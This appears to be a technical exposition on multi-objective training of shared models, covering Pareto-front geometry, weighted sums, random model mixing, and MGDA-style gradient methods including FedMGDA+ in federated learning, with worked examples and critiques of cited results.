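| Direction s | Excess loss of task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.894, 0, 0.447) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| (0.894, 0, 0.447) | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

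In the first row, the three products are −0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the network recovers 0.36 of each task. Rotating s by 120° about the third axis moves the minus sign to another task and leaves the losses unchanged. Three surfaces therefore meet at this balanced point.

No weights select the point with a loss of 0.64 on every task. Its weighted loss is 0.64 for any weights that sum to 1, and at least one task must have a weight of 1/3 or more. If that is task 1, the second row has a weighted loss of 0.8 − 0.6λ₁, which is at most 0.60. If it is task 2 or 3, a rotated copy of the second row also has a weighted loss of at most 0.60.

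The balanced point is nevertheless Pareto optimal. For these predictors the ellipsoid's equation is

4(v₁² + v₂² + v₃²) + 2(v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + v₂v₃) = 3.6.

A network at least as good as the balanced point on every task would need products of sizes a, b and c, all at least 0.6. If all three products had the same sign, the left side would be at least 6.48. If task 1's product had the opposite sign from the other two, the left side would equal (a − b)² + (a − c)² + (b + c)² + 2(a² + b² + c²). The last two terms add up to at least 1.44 + 2.16 = 3.6, with equality only when a, b and c are all 0.6. The same bound holds if task 2 or task 3 has the opposite sign, so no network dominates the balanced point.

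In this symmetric family, the balanced crossing is Pareto optimal only if the inner products are −1/3 or higher. Hu, Xian and colleagues illustrate their theory with the same arrangement at inner products of about −0.44 and describe the crossing as Pareto optimal, but at those values it is not. It recovers 0.216 of each task, while s = (1, 0, 0) recovers more of all three (0.96, 0.24 and 0.24). Their theorem still holds, because it requires only some unreachable optimum, and the surfaces also cross elsewhere.

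### The condition for reaching the whole front

Flipping the sign of a predictor ŷᵢ doesn't change the achievable losses, since the task's head can flip it back. Hu, Xian and colleagues prove that for q = 1 the front lies on a single surface exactly when some choice of flips makes every pairwise inner product of the predictors non-negative. If such flips exist, every Pareto-optimal model minimises some weighted sum of the task losses. This implication assumes only that the ŷᵢ are linearly independent.

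The converse, that weighted sums miss part of the front whenever no such flips exist, needs two assumptions for general k. The front must be connected, so that it must pass from one surface to another, and the optimum at the crossing must lie in the front's relative interior, not on its edge. For three tasks, they prove the converse without either assumption. A matching theorem for q = k − 1 applies the same sign condition to the inverse table G⁻¹.

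The condition always holds for two tasks, because one flip makes a negative inner product positive. With three tasks, each flip changes the signs of two of the three inner products, so the product of the three signs never changes. The condition fails whenever that product is negative, as it is in the worked case.

If the predictors for k tasks are independent draws from a distribution symmetric about the origin, Hu, Xian and colleagues put the probability that the condition holds at 2^(−O(k²)). The k² arises because there are 2^(k(k−1)/2) patterns of signs among the pairs, and flips can repair only 2^(k−1) of them. If all patterns were equally likely, the condition would hold half the time for three tasks, one time in eight for four, and about one time in a thousand for six. They conclude that it generally fails in practice. That seems too quick, since people rarely train randomly chosen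 tasks together, and tasks whose best predictions are all positively correlated satisfy the condition without any flips.

The two theorems together imply that extra capacity does not steadily make the front more convex. If the inner products in the worked case are changed to +0.2, weighted sums reach the whole front with one hidden unit but not with two. With two, they miss a Pareto-optimal network with an excess loss of 0.28 on each task, because for any weights another network has a weighted loss of at most 0.267. With three hidden units, the front is a single point. At −0.2, weighted sums reach the whole front with two hidden units but not with one. No theorem covers widths strictly between 1 and k − 1, where Hu, Xian and colleagues expect the geometry to change smoothly.

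Uncorrelated tasks are the borderline case. With one hidden unit and perpendicular predictors of length 1, the recovered amounts always sum to 1, so the front is flat and no choice of weights makes a compromise the only optimum. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) gives a two-objective example in which all points on the front tie when both weights are one half.

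### The robot-arm experiment

Hu, Xian and colleagues tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot's seven joints from their positions, velocities and accelerations. They used three of the torques as tasks, which together fail the sign condition, and a linear network with q = 1 and 40,000 training examples.

They drew 100,000 random weightings and computed the best network for each directly, by matrix factorisation, so poor training cannot explain the results. The solutions clustered near the vertices of the front and along parts of its edges, fitting one or two torques well at the expense of the rest. MGDA and MGDA-UB, a variant that needs less computation, ended in the middle, with more even errors across the torques.

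To guarantee Pareto optimality, they ran both methods with full gradients until convergence. But because the losses are not convex, convergence guarantees only Pareto stationarity. They repeated the experiment with 300 random starts per method and plotted only solutions whose errors were all at most 1, which left 198 for MGDA and 240 for MGDA-UB. If the standardisation they describe covered the torques as well as the inputs, a head that always outputs zero has an error of exactly 1. Any solution with a larger error on some task is then not Pareto optimal, because zeroing that task's head would reduce its error without affecting the other tasks. In that case, about a third of the MGDA runs stopped at a dominated model. The experiment shows that MGDA can reach compromises that weighted sums miss, but not that it does so reliably.

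### Competition for capacity in larger models

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, analysed a linear network of any width N, but assumed that different tasks use perpendicular features. The total loss weights each task by its frequency in the data. A feature's utility is its task's frequency times the variance the feature explains, and the best network keeps only the N features with the highest utility. A rare task can lose all its features, even though the network could represent them.

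In this setting the front is convex at every width. By the Schur–Horn theorem, an N-dimensional subspace can capture the features in any proportions between 0 and 1 that sum to N, and those proportions form a convex set. But the front is made of flat pieces, so raising a rare task's weight changes nothing until its best feature overtakes the weakest one the network keeps and replaces it. Weighted sums can therefore give only coarse control over the trade-off, even when every point on the front minimizes some weighted sum.

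The competition also appears in language models. Huang and colleagues trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, with new tasks mixed in at set frequencies. Only the larger models learned the rare, complex tasks, and the gradients of different tasks interfered less with each other in those models.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) gives a limit that does not depend on linearity. The information a shared representation carries about each label, summed over labels, is at most the representation's capacity plus the redundancy among the labels. Suppose there are three yes-or-no labels, each with even odds, and the representation is limited to one bit. If the labels are independent, the total is at most one bit, so a representation that fully determines one label carries no information about the others. If the labels are identical,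 their redundancy is two bits, and one stored bit can determine all three. The limit bounds how good the compromises between labels can be, but it does not determine whether the front is convex.

Measuring gradient conflict cannot replace measuring the front itself. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) reports experiments with adapters, which are small trainable additions to a pre-trained model. A number called the rank sets an adapter's size. As the rank rose, conflict between tasks generally fell in Qwen, a large language model, but in BERT, an older and smaller model, the trend depended on the pair of tasks. For one pair, conflict tended to become more frequent even as the gradients moved closer to perpendicular, because the measure recorded only whether their inner product was negative.

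### One shared model for clients whose data differ

The theory of Hu, Xian and colleagues does not apply directly to federated averaging (FedAvg), because it assumes that all tasks have the same inputs and that each task has its own head. Clients with non-i.i.d. data usually have different inputs, and in FedAvg they share the whole model.

Sharing the head removes the effect in a linear network. With one common head a, the predictions are XWa, and the product Wa can be any vector of coefficients even when q = 1, so the network is equivalent to ordinary linear regression. Squared error is convex in those coefficients whatever a client's inputs are, so the front is convex. The folding argument applies more naturally to personalised schemes, in which clients share the lower layers and keep their own heads, but the clients' inputs still differ. Hu, Xian and colleagues can extend their analysis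 to differing inputs if the inputs' covariance matrices are proportional to one another, but they consider that assumption too restrictive.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, studied a setting closer to FedAvg, with one classifier for several groups and one loss per group. Call a class of classifiers convex if it contains the average of any two members' outputs. They prove that if the class is convex and so are the losses, as functions of the output, then the front is convex and weighted sums reach all of it. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, qualifies. With unlimited data and a classifier that can represent anything, they also give the minimiser for weights μₐ:

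h(x) = Σₐ μₐ p(x|a) p(y|x,a) / Σₐ μₐ p(x|a).

This formula averages the groups' label probabilities, p(y|x,a), giving a group more influence when its weight is higher and when the input x is more common in it. In the earlier case of an image that one client labels 7 and the other labels 1, the formula gives 7 a probability equal to the first client's weight, so varying the weight produces every compromise between the two labels. The front shrinks to a single point if the groups agree on every input's label probabilities or, in the limit, if the inputs reveal which group an example comes from.

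With a shared output, extra width does not remove real disagreement. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) points out that even a very large class of models may contain none that is best for every task. Width can, however, change the front's shape. Martinez and colleagues treat deep networks as a convex class because large enough ones can approximate any function. That argument does not cover networks of a fixed size, since representing the average of two networks' outputs may require a network twice as wide. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that the functions available to a fixed architecture typically form a non-convex set, which can have arbitrarily large holes.

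Averaging many small parts tends to fill such holes. For example, the average of n numbers that are each 0 or 1 can be 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, so the gaps shrink as n grows. In *Asymptotic convexity of wide and shallow neural networks*, Borkar and Pandit (2025) apply this idea to a simple model of a network that averages many small components, and show that the model becomes convex in the limit. They consider a single loss, not a Pareto front. Together with the theorem of Martinez and colleagues, their result suggests that the front of one shared network should become closer to convex as the network widens, but this is a conjecture.

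Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) assume in *SURF* that some one-to-one change of variables makes every loss strongly convex. Under this assumption, called hidden convexity, weighted sums reach the whole front. The earlier substitution w = v³ works on the same principle. Researchers have proved hidden convexity for some problems, including finite reinforcement learning problems with a penalty for deviating from a reference policy. It remains an assumption for neural networks trained on clients with non-i.i.d. data.

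Measurements don't answer the question either, since they concern other objectives. *PINNverse* (2025), on networks that must fit both data and physical equations, states that fronts in practice typically mix convex and concave regions. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) found a front in two separate pieces on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, but its axes were error rate and disparity between demographic groups. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared weighted sums with a method that can reach concave regions on Adult, a dataset about incomes, and the two fronts looked much alike. *AutoScale* (2025) cites several large experiments in which weighted sums matched the specialised optimisers, so missing any concave regions may often make little difference.

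### Choosing between models at random

Hu, Xian and colleagues propose training several networks on differently weighted sums of the losses and picking one at random for each prediction. As with the earlier mixture of models A and B, this averages the networks' losses. Mixing enough networks fills in all the non-convex parts of the front, so the front of expected losses is convex.

In the two-client example, a coin flip between w = 1 and w = −1 gives each client an expected loss of 0.491, compared with 0.632 at w = 0. In the three-task case, a coin flip between the second and third rows of the table gives every task an expected excess loss of 0.60, compared with 0.64 at the balanced point. On SARCOS, random mixtures left no gap in the middle of the region and dominated the MGDA solutions that had seemed to show the advantage of a specialised optimiser.

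The idea has a longer history in research on fair classification. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) uses randomised classifiers because they allow better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) proves that, under three common definitions of fairness, the best randomised classifier is in general more accurate than the best deterministic one.

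*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) shows that randomising is pointless when the class of models is convex and the loss is strictly convex, because a single averaged model then has a strictly lower loss for every group than a random mixture of different models. Randomising also takes memory. The coin flip in the three-task case needs two networks of width one, while a single network of width two has an excess loss of only 0.20 on each task. Compared with that network, the mixture saves only computation, since each prediction uses one hidden unit instead of two.

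Whether a convex front of expected losses makes the missed region unimportant depends on how often someone flips the coin. If two hospitals flip once and deploy the winner, one gets a loss of 0 and the other 0.982. The procedure is fair, but the outcome is as unequal as any on the front. If they flip for every patient, each hospital's average loss over thousands of patients will be close to 0.491, which is a real compromise for the hospitals. It is less real for patients, who get a good or bad prediction by luck, and perhaps a different one on the next visit. Fixing the draw for each patient would make the scores repeatable, but it would also permanently assign some patients to the model that suits their hospital worse. At w = 0 everyone gets the same mediocre model. Someone who minds a few very bad predictions more than many mediocre ones could reasonably prefer it, despite its higher average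 loss.

Choosing between the two models by coin flip also makes sense only if the system cannot, or may not, use the client's identity. Otherwise client 1 could always use w = 1 and client 2 always w = −1, and both losses would be zero. The usual reasons for requiring a single model, such as equal treatment or having only one system to audit, also tend to count against choosing randomly between two.

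## How does multiple gradient descent find an update that helps every client?

At every training step, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes new client weights from the current gradients, instead of fixing them before training, so that the combined update lowers every client's loss. Researchers discovered the method more than once. Mohajer Hamidi and Yang credit Mukai (1980), Fliege and Svaiter (2000) and Désidéri (2012). Désidéri gave it its present name. Sener and Koltun (2018) adapted it to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, with tasks as the objectives.

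### Deriving the update

Write gᵢ for client i's gradient at the current model x, and let the next model be x − ηd, where η is the step size. To first order, client i's loss falls by η(gᵢ·d). MGDA looks for the d that makes the smallest of these falls as large as possible. Lengthening a good d would always seem to improve it, so the problem needs a limit on length. Subtracting half the squared length provides one:

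maximise over d: minᵢ gᵢ·d − ½‖d‖².

The solution takes four steps.

1. The smallest of several numbers is also the smallest weighted average of them. So minᵢ gᵢ·d equals the minimum of g_λ·d, where g_λ = Σ λᵢgᵢ and the weights λᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1.
2. The expression g_λ·d − ½‖d‖² is concave in d and linear in λ. A minimax theorem therefore allows the maximum over d and the minimum over λ to change places.
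3. For fixed weights, the best d is g_λ itself, which gives the value ½‖g_λ‖².
4. It remains to choose the weights that make g_λ as short as possible.

Step 4 is the dual problem, which has one unknown per client, whereas the original has one per parameter. Its solution g is the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, and the length of g is the stationarity gap G(x). *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead requires d to have length at most 1, which gives the same direction.

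As the earlier proof about stationarity showed, every loss falls by at least ‖g‖² per unit of step size. The slowest falls by exactly that much, because the original problem and its dual have the same value, so minᵢ gᵢ·g − ½‖g‖² = ½‖g‖², and hence minᵢ gᵢ·g = ‖g‖². The weighted average of the rates, Σ λᵢ(gᵢ·g), is also ‖g‖², so every client with a positive weight must improve at exactly this minimum rate.

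These rates hold for very small steps. Finite steps can also lower every client's loss. If no client's gradient changes by more than L times the distance moved, a step size η of at most 1/L lowers each loss by at least ½η‖g‖².

Hu and colleagues reach the same update in *FedMGDA+* from a different starting point. They choose the next model to minimise the largest change in any client's loss from its value at the current model. MGDA uses only the gradients of the losses, not their current values, so it gives no priority to a client that is doing badly, whereas minimising the largest loss would favour the worst-off client. For the same reason, a client cannot gain influence by adding a constant to its loss.

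### Two gradients by hand

For two clients, Sener and Koltun give the weight on g₁ in closed form:

λ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², cut off at 0 and 1.

Suppose clients 1 and 2 have gradients g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The average gradient is (1.5, 0.5), and its inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 6 and −1. A small step against the average therefore lowers client 1's loss quickly but raises client 2's.

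The formula gives λ = 6/26, or about 0.23. MGDA's update is then 0.23·(4, 0) + 0.77·(−1, 1), which is about (0.154, 0.769). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.615, so both losses fall at the same rate. Protecting client 2 in this way makes the average loss fall more slowly, by 0.615 per unit of step size compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

The cut-off matters when the gradients point in similar directions but have different lengths. If g₂ were (1, 1), the formula would give a negative λ, so MGDA would use g₂ alone. Client 2's loss would fall at a rate of 2 and client 1's at a rate of 4, even though client 1's gradient had zero weight.

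### Many clients

With more than two clients there is no simple formula, and the weights come from a quadratic programme: minimise ‖Σ λᵢgᵢ‖² over non-negative weights that sum to 1. The only data it needs are the inner products of all pairs of gradients, so a model with millions of parameters and 20 clients requires a 20-by-20 table. Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which works as follows:

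1. Start with equal weights.
2. Find the client whose loss falls most slowly (or rises fastest) under the current combination.
3. Shift weight to that client until the combination is as short as possible. The two-gradient formula gives the right amount, with the current combination as one vector and the client's gradient as the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the shifts become negligible.

Suppose a third client with gradient (1, −0.5) joins the two above. The algorithm first shifts weight to client 2 and then to client 3. The final weights are 0, 0.44 and 0.56, and the update is (0.12, 0.16). Client 1's loss falls at a rate of 0.48, but the losses of clients 2 and 3 fall at only 0.04. Before client 3 joined, the losses of clients 1 and 2 both fell at 0.615. Adding a client cannot lengthen the shortest vector in the convex hull, because the new hull contains the old one. The progress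 that MGDA can guarantee to every client therefore shrinks, or at best stays the same, as clients join.

### Small gradients dominate

A loss with a small gradient cannot fall quickly in any direction, so it tends to limit the smallest improvement among the clients. For example, when the gradients are perpendicular, the weights are proportional to 1/‖gᵢ‖², and every client's loss improves at the same rate, 1/Σ(1/‖gᵢ‖²). A single client whose gradient has length 0.01 keeps this rate below 0.0001.

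The units of the losses therefore affect the update. In the two-client example, multiplying client 1's loss by a constant has the following effect, with both rates in the original units:

| Client 1's loss multiplied by | Weight on client 1 | Fall in client 1's loss | Fall in client 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.541 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.095 | 0.951 |

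A client that inflates its loss gains influence in a weighted average but loses influence under MGDA, because MGDA makes the rescaled losses fall at the same rate.

Gradients also become small when the model is close to a client's optimum, or so far from it that the loss has levelled off. This can slow training, as in the earlier example with exponential losses, where client 1's optimum is 1 and client 2's is −1. At w = −3 both losses fall as w increases, but client 1's gradient is about −0.0000009 and client 2's is −0.073. MGDA follows client 1's gradient because it is shorter. With a step size of 0.05, it takes about three million steps to come within 0.04 of w = −1. Following client 2's gradient alone takes about 130 steps.

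Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, saw a similar problem when they treated each training image as a separate objective. On 1,024 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, MGDA reached a test accuracy of 32.9%, compared with 47.7% for plain averaging. They attribute the difference to MGDA's sensitivity to small gradients, because the whole update is close to zero whenever any one gradient in the batch is.

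*FedMGDA+* divides each gradient by its length before computing the weights, so the weights don't depend on the units of each client's loss. For two clients, each loss then falls in proportion to the length of its own gradient. But when a client's gradient is close to zero, this division can scale up its sampling noise to the same length as the other clients' normalized gradients.

### The cost of separate gradients

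Ordinary training adds the losses together first, so each step needs only one backward pass, the computation that produces a gradient. MGDA has to keep the gradients separate, so it needs one pass per loss. In federated learning the clients compute their own gradients anyway, but a single machine has to run every pass itself. Sener and Koltun used MGDA to train a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, with one loss per attribute, and training took 429.9 hours.

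Their shortcut reduced this to 16.1 hours, with a slightly lower average error. It calculates the weights from gradients with respect to the network's shared representation, which need only one backward pass. Sener and Koltun state that the update still lowers every loss if the Jacobian of the representation with respect to the parameters has full rank, but full rank does not guarantee this. Suppose the representation consists of z₁ = 4x₁ and z₂ = x₂ − x₁, and the two losses are z₁ and z₂. The parameter gradients are (4, 0) and (−1, 1), as before, but the gradients with respect to the representation are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The shortcut therefore chooses equal weights and raises client 2's loss.

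The shortcut is even less suitable for clients than for tasks. If clients hold different examples, each client's loss depends only on the representations of its own examples, so the gradients the shortcut uses are always perpendicular, which hides any conflict between clients.

Quinton and Rey save memory without approximating. They accumulate the gradients' inner products layer by layer, so they don't have to store all the gradients at once, and then run one ordinary backward pass with the resulting weights. In their image experiments, this reduced memory use by 87% to 93%.

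### More clients than parameters

MGDA can still find an update that helps every client when the participating clients outnumber the model's parameters, although Hu and colleagues warn that it stops immediately in that case. With that many gradients, some combination of them is zero, but stationarity also requires the weights to be non-negative. For example, if a model has one parameter and a thousand clients all have positive gradients, reducing the parameter helps everyone.

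The warning becomes accurate with somewhat more clients. For gradients that point in independent random directions, Wendel's theorem of 1962 gives the probability that no common descent direction exists. With 10 parameters, it is 0.1% for 11 clients, exactly 50% for 20, and over 99.9% for 40. With 40 clients, then, almost any model counts as stationary, however poor it is. Neural networks usually have far more parameters than clients, so the problem mainly concerns small models. It can also arise in a large network if the clients' gradients vary in only a few directions.

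### Where MGDA stops

Which Pareto-optimal model MGDA reaches depends on where it starts. In the exponential example, if MGDA starts at w = −3, it stops at client 2's optimum, w = −1, because client 2's gradient is zero there. By symmetry, if it starts at w = 3, it stops at client 1's optimum, w = 1. Between −1 and 1, the two gradients have opposite signs, so some convex combination of them is zero and MGDA does not move. If it starts at w = 0, the even compromise that does not minimize any weighted sum of the losses, it stays there, but it would also stay at 0.3 or 0.9.

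With more parameters, MGDA can reach a compromise from outside the Pareto set. In the earlier toy model with optima at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the shortest vector in the hull points to the current model from the nearest point on the segment between the optima. MGDA therefore moves straight to that nearest point, so a start at (0.3, 2) ends at (0.3, 0). If the exponential example is given a second parameter, a start at (0, 1) ends at (0, 0) by symmetry. MGDA can reach models that weighted sums miss, but whether it does depends on where it starts.

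Liu and colleagues tested this on a two-parameter problem with five starting points. Gradient descent on the average loss got stuck in two of the five runs. MGDA reached the Pareto set in every run, but at different points. They consider the varying endpoints a weakness because MGDA may favour one objective and neglect the rest.

Moving from one Pareto-optimal model to another with different losses raises at least one client's loss, by definition. Any method with MGDA's guarantee that no client's loss ever rises must therefore keep the losses of the first Pareto-optimal model it reaches, even if another would be a better compromise.

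### Variants that change the update

Several later methods keep the separate gradients but combine them differently. For g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), these are the rates at which the losses fall when each method moves the model the same short distance:

| Method | Direction (length 1) | Fall in client 1's loss | Fall in client 2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.79 | −0.63 |
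| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.66, 0.75) | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| PCGrad and UPGrad | (0.55, 0.83) | 2.22 | 0.28 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.38, 0.92) | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| MGDA | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.78 | 0.78 |

CAGrad, by Liu and colleagues, also maximises the smallest improvement, but only among updates within a distance c‖g₀‖ of the average gradient g₀. Setting c to 0 gives the plain average, and the direction approaches MGDA's as c grows. When c is below 1, every sufficiently small step lowers the average loss, and training converges to a stationary point of that average. However, CAGrad no longer guarantees that every client's loss falls, and with c = 0.4 in the example, client 2's loss still rises. CAGrad with c below 1 also cannot stay at compromises that are not stationary points of the average loss. In the exponential example, training that starts at w = 0.01 ends at 0.9575, as it does with plain averaging.

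PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes conflicts between gradients pair by pair. If gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, it removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ. It compares each gradient with all the others in random order and adds up the results. In the example, (4, 0) becomes (2, 2) and (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1), so the update is (2, 3). With two clients the update never opposes either gradient, but Quinton and Rey point out that with three or more it can, because removing one conflict may create another.

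For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges either to a minimum of the summed loss or to a model where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. When both clients' gradients are non-zero, exact opposition is equivalent to Pareto stationarity. Models with exactly opposed gradients therefore include the compromises, such as w = 0, that weighted sums cannot reach. Yu and colleagues nevertheless regard this outcome as a possible failure, and argue that the noise in small-batch gradients makes it unlikely.

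### Bargaining over each step

Nash-MTL treats each update as a negotiation. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, define each player's gain as gᵢ·d, and if the players fail to agree, the model stays where it is. They then apply the solution that the mathematician John Nash derived from a few axioms, which maximises the product of the gains over all updates of limited length. The weights αᵢ satisfy

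αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·d), where d = Σ αⱼgⱼ.

A client that already gains a lot from the update therefore receives a small weight. Under one of Nash's axioms, rescaling a player's gains must not change the agreement, so multiplying client 1's loss by 10 leaves d unchanged. For two clients, the method amounts to dividing each gradient by its length and adding the results.

Calculating the weights slows training. On ten simulated robot tasks, Navon and colleagues measured 40.7 seconds per episode, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training on all ten tasks. When they recomputed the weights only once every 100 steps, the time fell to 7.9 seconds, and the average success rate fell from 91% to 87%.

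Chen and colleagues describe FairGrad, a generalisation in which αᵢ = (gᵢ·d)^(−γ). Setting γ to 0 gives the plain sum of the gradients, setting it to 1 gives Nash-MTL, and as γ becomes very large the direction approaches MGDA's. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) gives the players unequal bargaining power by weighting the logarithms of their gains. This tilts each step towards preferred losses, but it cannot move a model that is already Pareto stationary, because no agreement there would help every player. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) uses the same bargaining rule to merge specialised parts of one network.

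### When one client has nothing left to gain

MGDA can halt when one client's gradient vanishes. UPGrad, by Quinton and Rey, addresses this by replacing each client's gradient with the closest vector that conflicts with no client's gradient, then averaging these vectors. The average also conflicts with no client's gradient, however many clients there are. Each client's contribution is proportional to the size of its own gradient, so a small gradient contributes little but does not shrink the other contributions. UPGrad solves one small quadratic programme per client at each step. For two clients with conflicting gradients, its update is half of PCGrad's.

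UPGrad behaves differently from MGDA and Nash-MTL in an example with two convex losses. Client 1's loss is half the squared distance from the model to the line segment between (−1, 0) and (2, 0). Client 2's loss is half the squared distance from the model to (1, 0). That point lies on the segment, so the model (1, 0) gives both clients zero loss with no trade-off. Training starts at (−0.5, 0.2), where the gradients are (0, 0.2) for client 1 and (−1.5, 0.2) for client 2.

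- MGDA follows the shorter gradient, moves straight to the segment and stops at (−0.5, 0). Client 1's gradient is zero there, while client 2's loss is still 1.125.
- Nash-MTL, with the step size from its convergence theorem, stops at about (−0.32, 0). Its steps shrink along with client 1's gradient.
- UPGrad finds no conflict, averages the two gradients and reaches (1, 0).

The second result contradicts a theorem of Navon and colleagues. They state that Nash-MTL converges to a Pareto-optimal model if the losses are convex and the gradients stay linearly independent until the model is Pareto stationary. Both conditions hold in the example, but the model at (−0.32, 0) is only weakly Pareto optimal.

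Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad's losses converge to the Pareto front if the losses are smooth and convex, the front is closed and bounded, and every model is either Pareto optimal or dominated by a model that is. Their proof also assumes that the weights in the update stay bounded throughout training, which nobody can check in advance. Like MGDA, UPGrad does not control which compromise it reaches. In the exponential example, when w is between −1 and 1, zero is the only update that opposes neither client, so UPGrad also stays wherever it starts.

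## What changes when the method runs across clients that keep their data?

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) uses the exact gradient of every client at every step. In federated learning, only some clients take part in each round, and each sends the result of several local training steps rather than an exact gradient. FedMGDA+, by Hu and colleagues, adapts MGDA to these conditions. The clients keep their data, but the server has to see each client's update separately, whereas FedAvg could in principle work from their weighted sum alone. Hu and colleagues leave a privacy guarantee to future work.

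### One round of FedMGDA+

Each round has five steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction p of the clients and sends them the current model w.
2. Each of these clients splits its data into batches and takes one gradient step per batch, for k passes over the data. It sends back its update gᵢ, which is the starting model minus the final one.
3. The server divides each update by its length to get a unit vector uᵢ = gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖.
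4. The server solves a quadratic programme for the weights λᵢ that make ‖Σ λᵢuᵢ‖ as small as possible. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, and each must lie within ε of a default weight.
5. The server moves the model to w − η Σ λᵢuᵢ, where η is the server's own step size.

If a client takes one step on all its data, uᵢ is its exact gradient scaled to length 1. After more steps, uᵢ only approximates that direction.

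Setting ε to 0 forces the server to use the default weights in step 4. If the server also skips step 3 and uses η = 1, the method is exactly FedAvg, because subtracting the weighted average of the updates from w gives the weighted average of the clients' final models. If the server keeps step 3, the method is a variant of FedAvg that gives all updates the same length before averaging them. Setting ε to 1 removes the limit, since two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. The server then runs MGDA on the normalised updates, or plain MGDA if it skips step 3.

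Hu and colleagues present values in between as a balance between average performance and fairness. These values can also cost a participant its protection. Suppose clients 1 and 2 both have the normalised update (1, 0), client 3 has (−0.8, 0.6), and the default weights are one third each. The table gives the rate at which each loss falls, relative to the length of that client's gradient:

| ε | Weight on client 3 | Fall in the losses of clients 1 and 2 | Fall in client 3's loss |
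|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Client 3's loss still rises at ε = 0.1 and stops rising only when ε reaches 1/9. A common descent direction is guaranteed only when the limit does not bind.

In plain MGDA the update shrinks as the gradients do. FedMGDA+ normalises the clients' updates, so if they all point the same way, their combination has length 1 however close the model is to an optimum that the clients share. The server's step size therefore has to shrink for training to settle. In the 2022 version of *Federated Learning Meets Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues multiply the step size by a fixed factor every 100 rounds.

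### Accuracy and spread across clients

Their main experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They sorted the images by class, cut them into 500 pieces and gave five random pieces to each of 100 clients, so no client had more than five classes. Each client had 400 images for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. In each round, clients made one pass over their training data, either in batches of ten (40 local steps) or in a single batch (one step).

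The results below use 20 clients per round and are averaged over four runs. The spread is the standard deviation of test accuracy across clients, and the last column is the average accuracy of the 5% of clients with the lowest accuracy. For methods with several settings, the row shows the setting with the highest average accuracy.

| Local steps | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Spread (points) | Worst 5% (%) |
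|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | FedAvg | 69.8 | 13.2 | 47.0 |
| 40 | FedAvg, normalised updates | 70.5 | 15.2 | 39.5 |
| 40 | Plain MGDA | 66.5 | 23.2 | 19.5 |
| 40 | FedMGDA+ | 70.6 | 16.2 | 36.0 |
| 1 | FedAvg | 67.8 | 13.8 | 43.0 |
| 1 | FedAvg, normalised updates | 69.0 | 14.2 | 42.5 |
| 1 | Plain MGDA | 65.2 | 16.5 | 34.0 |
| 1 | FedMGDA+ | 70.1 | 13.5 | 44.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that FedMGDA+ has the best average accuracy and clearly beats plain MGDA. The table supports both points, but it gives little reason to credit the quadratic programme for the gains. Normalised averaging, which uses fixed weights, comes within 0.1 points of FedMGDA+ with 40 local steps and within 1.1 with one. FedMGDA+ is also not reliably fairer. With 40 steps, its most accurate setting is 11 points less accurate than FedAvg on the worst-off clients. With one step, it does slightly better than FedAvg on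 all three measures, but FedAvg's average varied by 3.2 points between runs. The spreads are also quite noisy: with 50 test images, the measured accuracy of a client whose true accuracy is 70% will vary by about 6.5 points by chance.

The step size mattered more than these differences. With one local step, η = 1 and no decay, FedMGDA+ averaged 6.5%, which is worse than guessing. Normalised averaging with the same settings reached 66.1%.

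In a separate test, Hu and colleagues skipped the normalisation and varied ε from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the results moved gradually from those of FedAvg to those of plain MGDA. As expected, FedAvg had the lowest average training loss, which it aims to minimise, but some intermediate values of ε gave higher test accuracy when client data differed. They report similar curves for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, but don't provide a table of the numbers.

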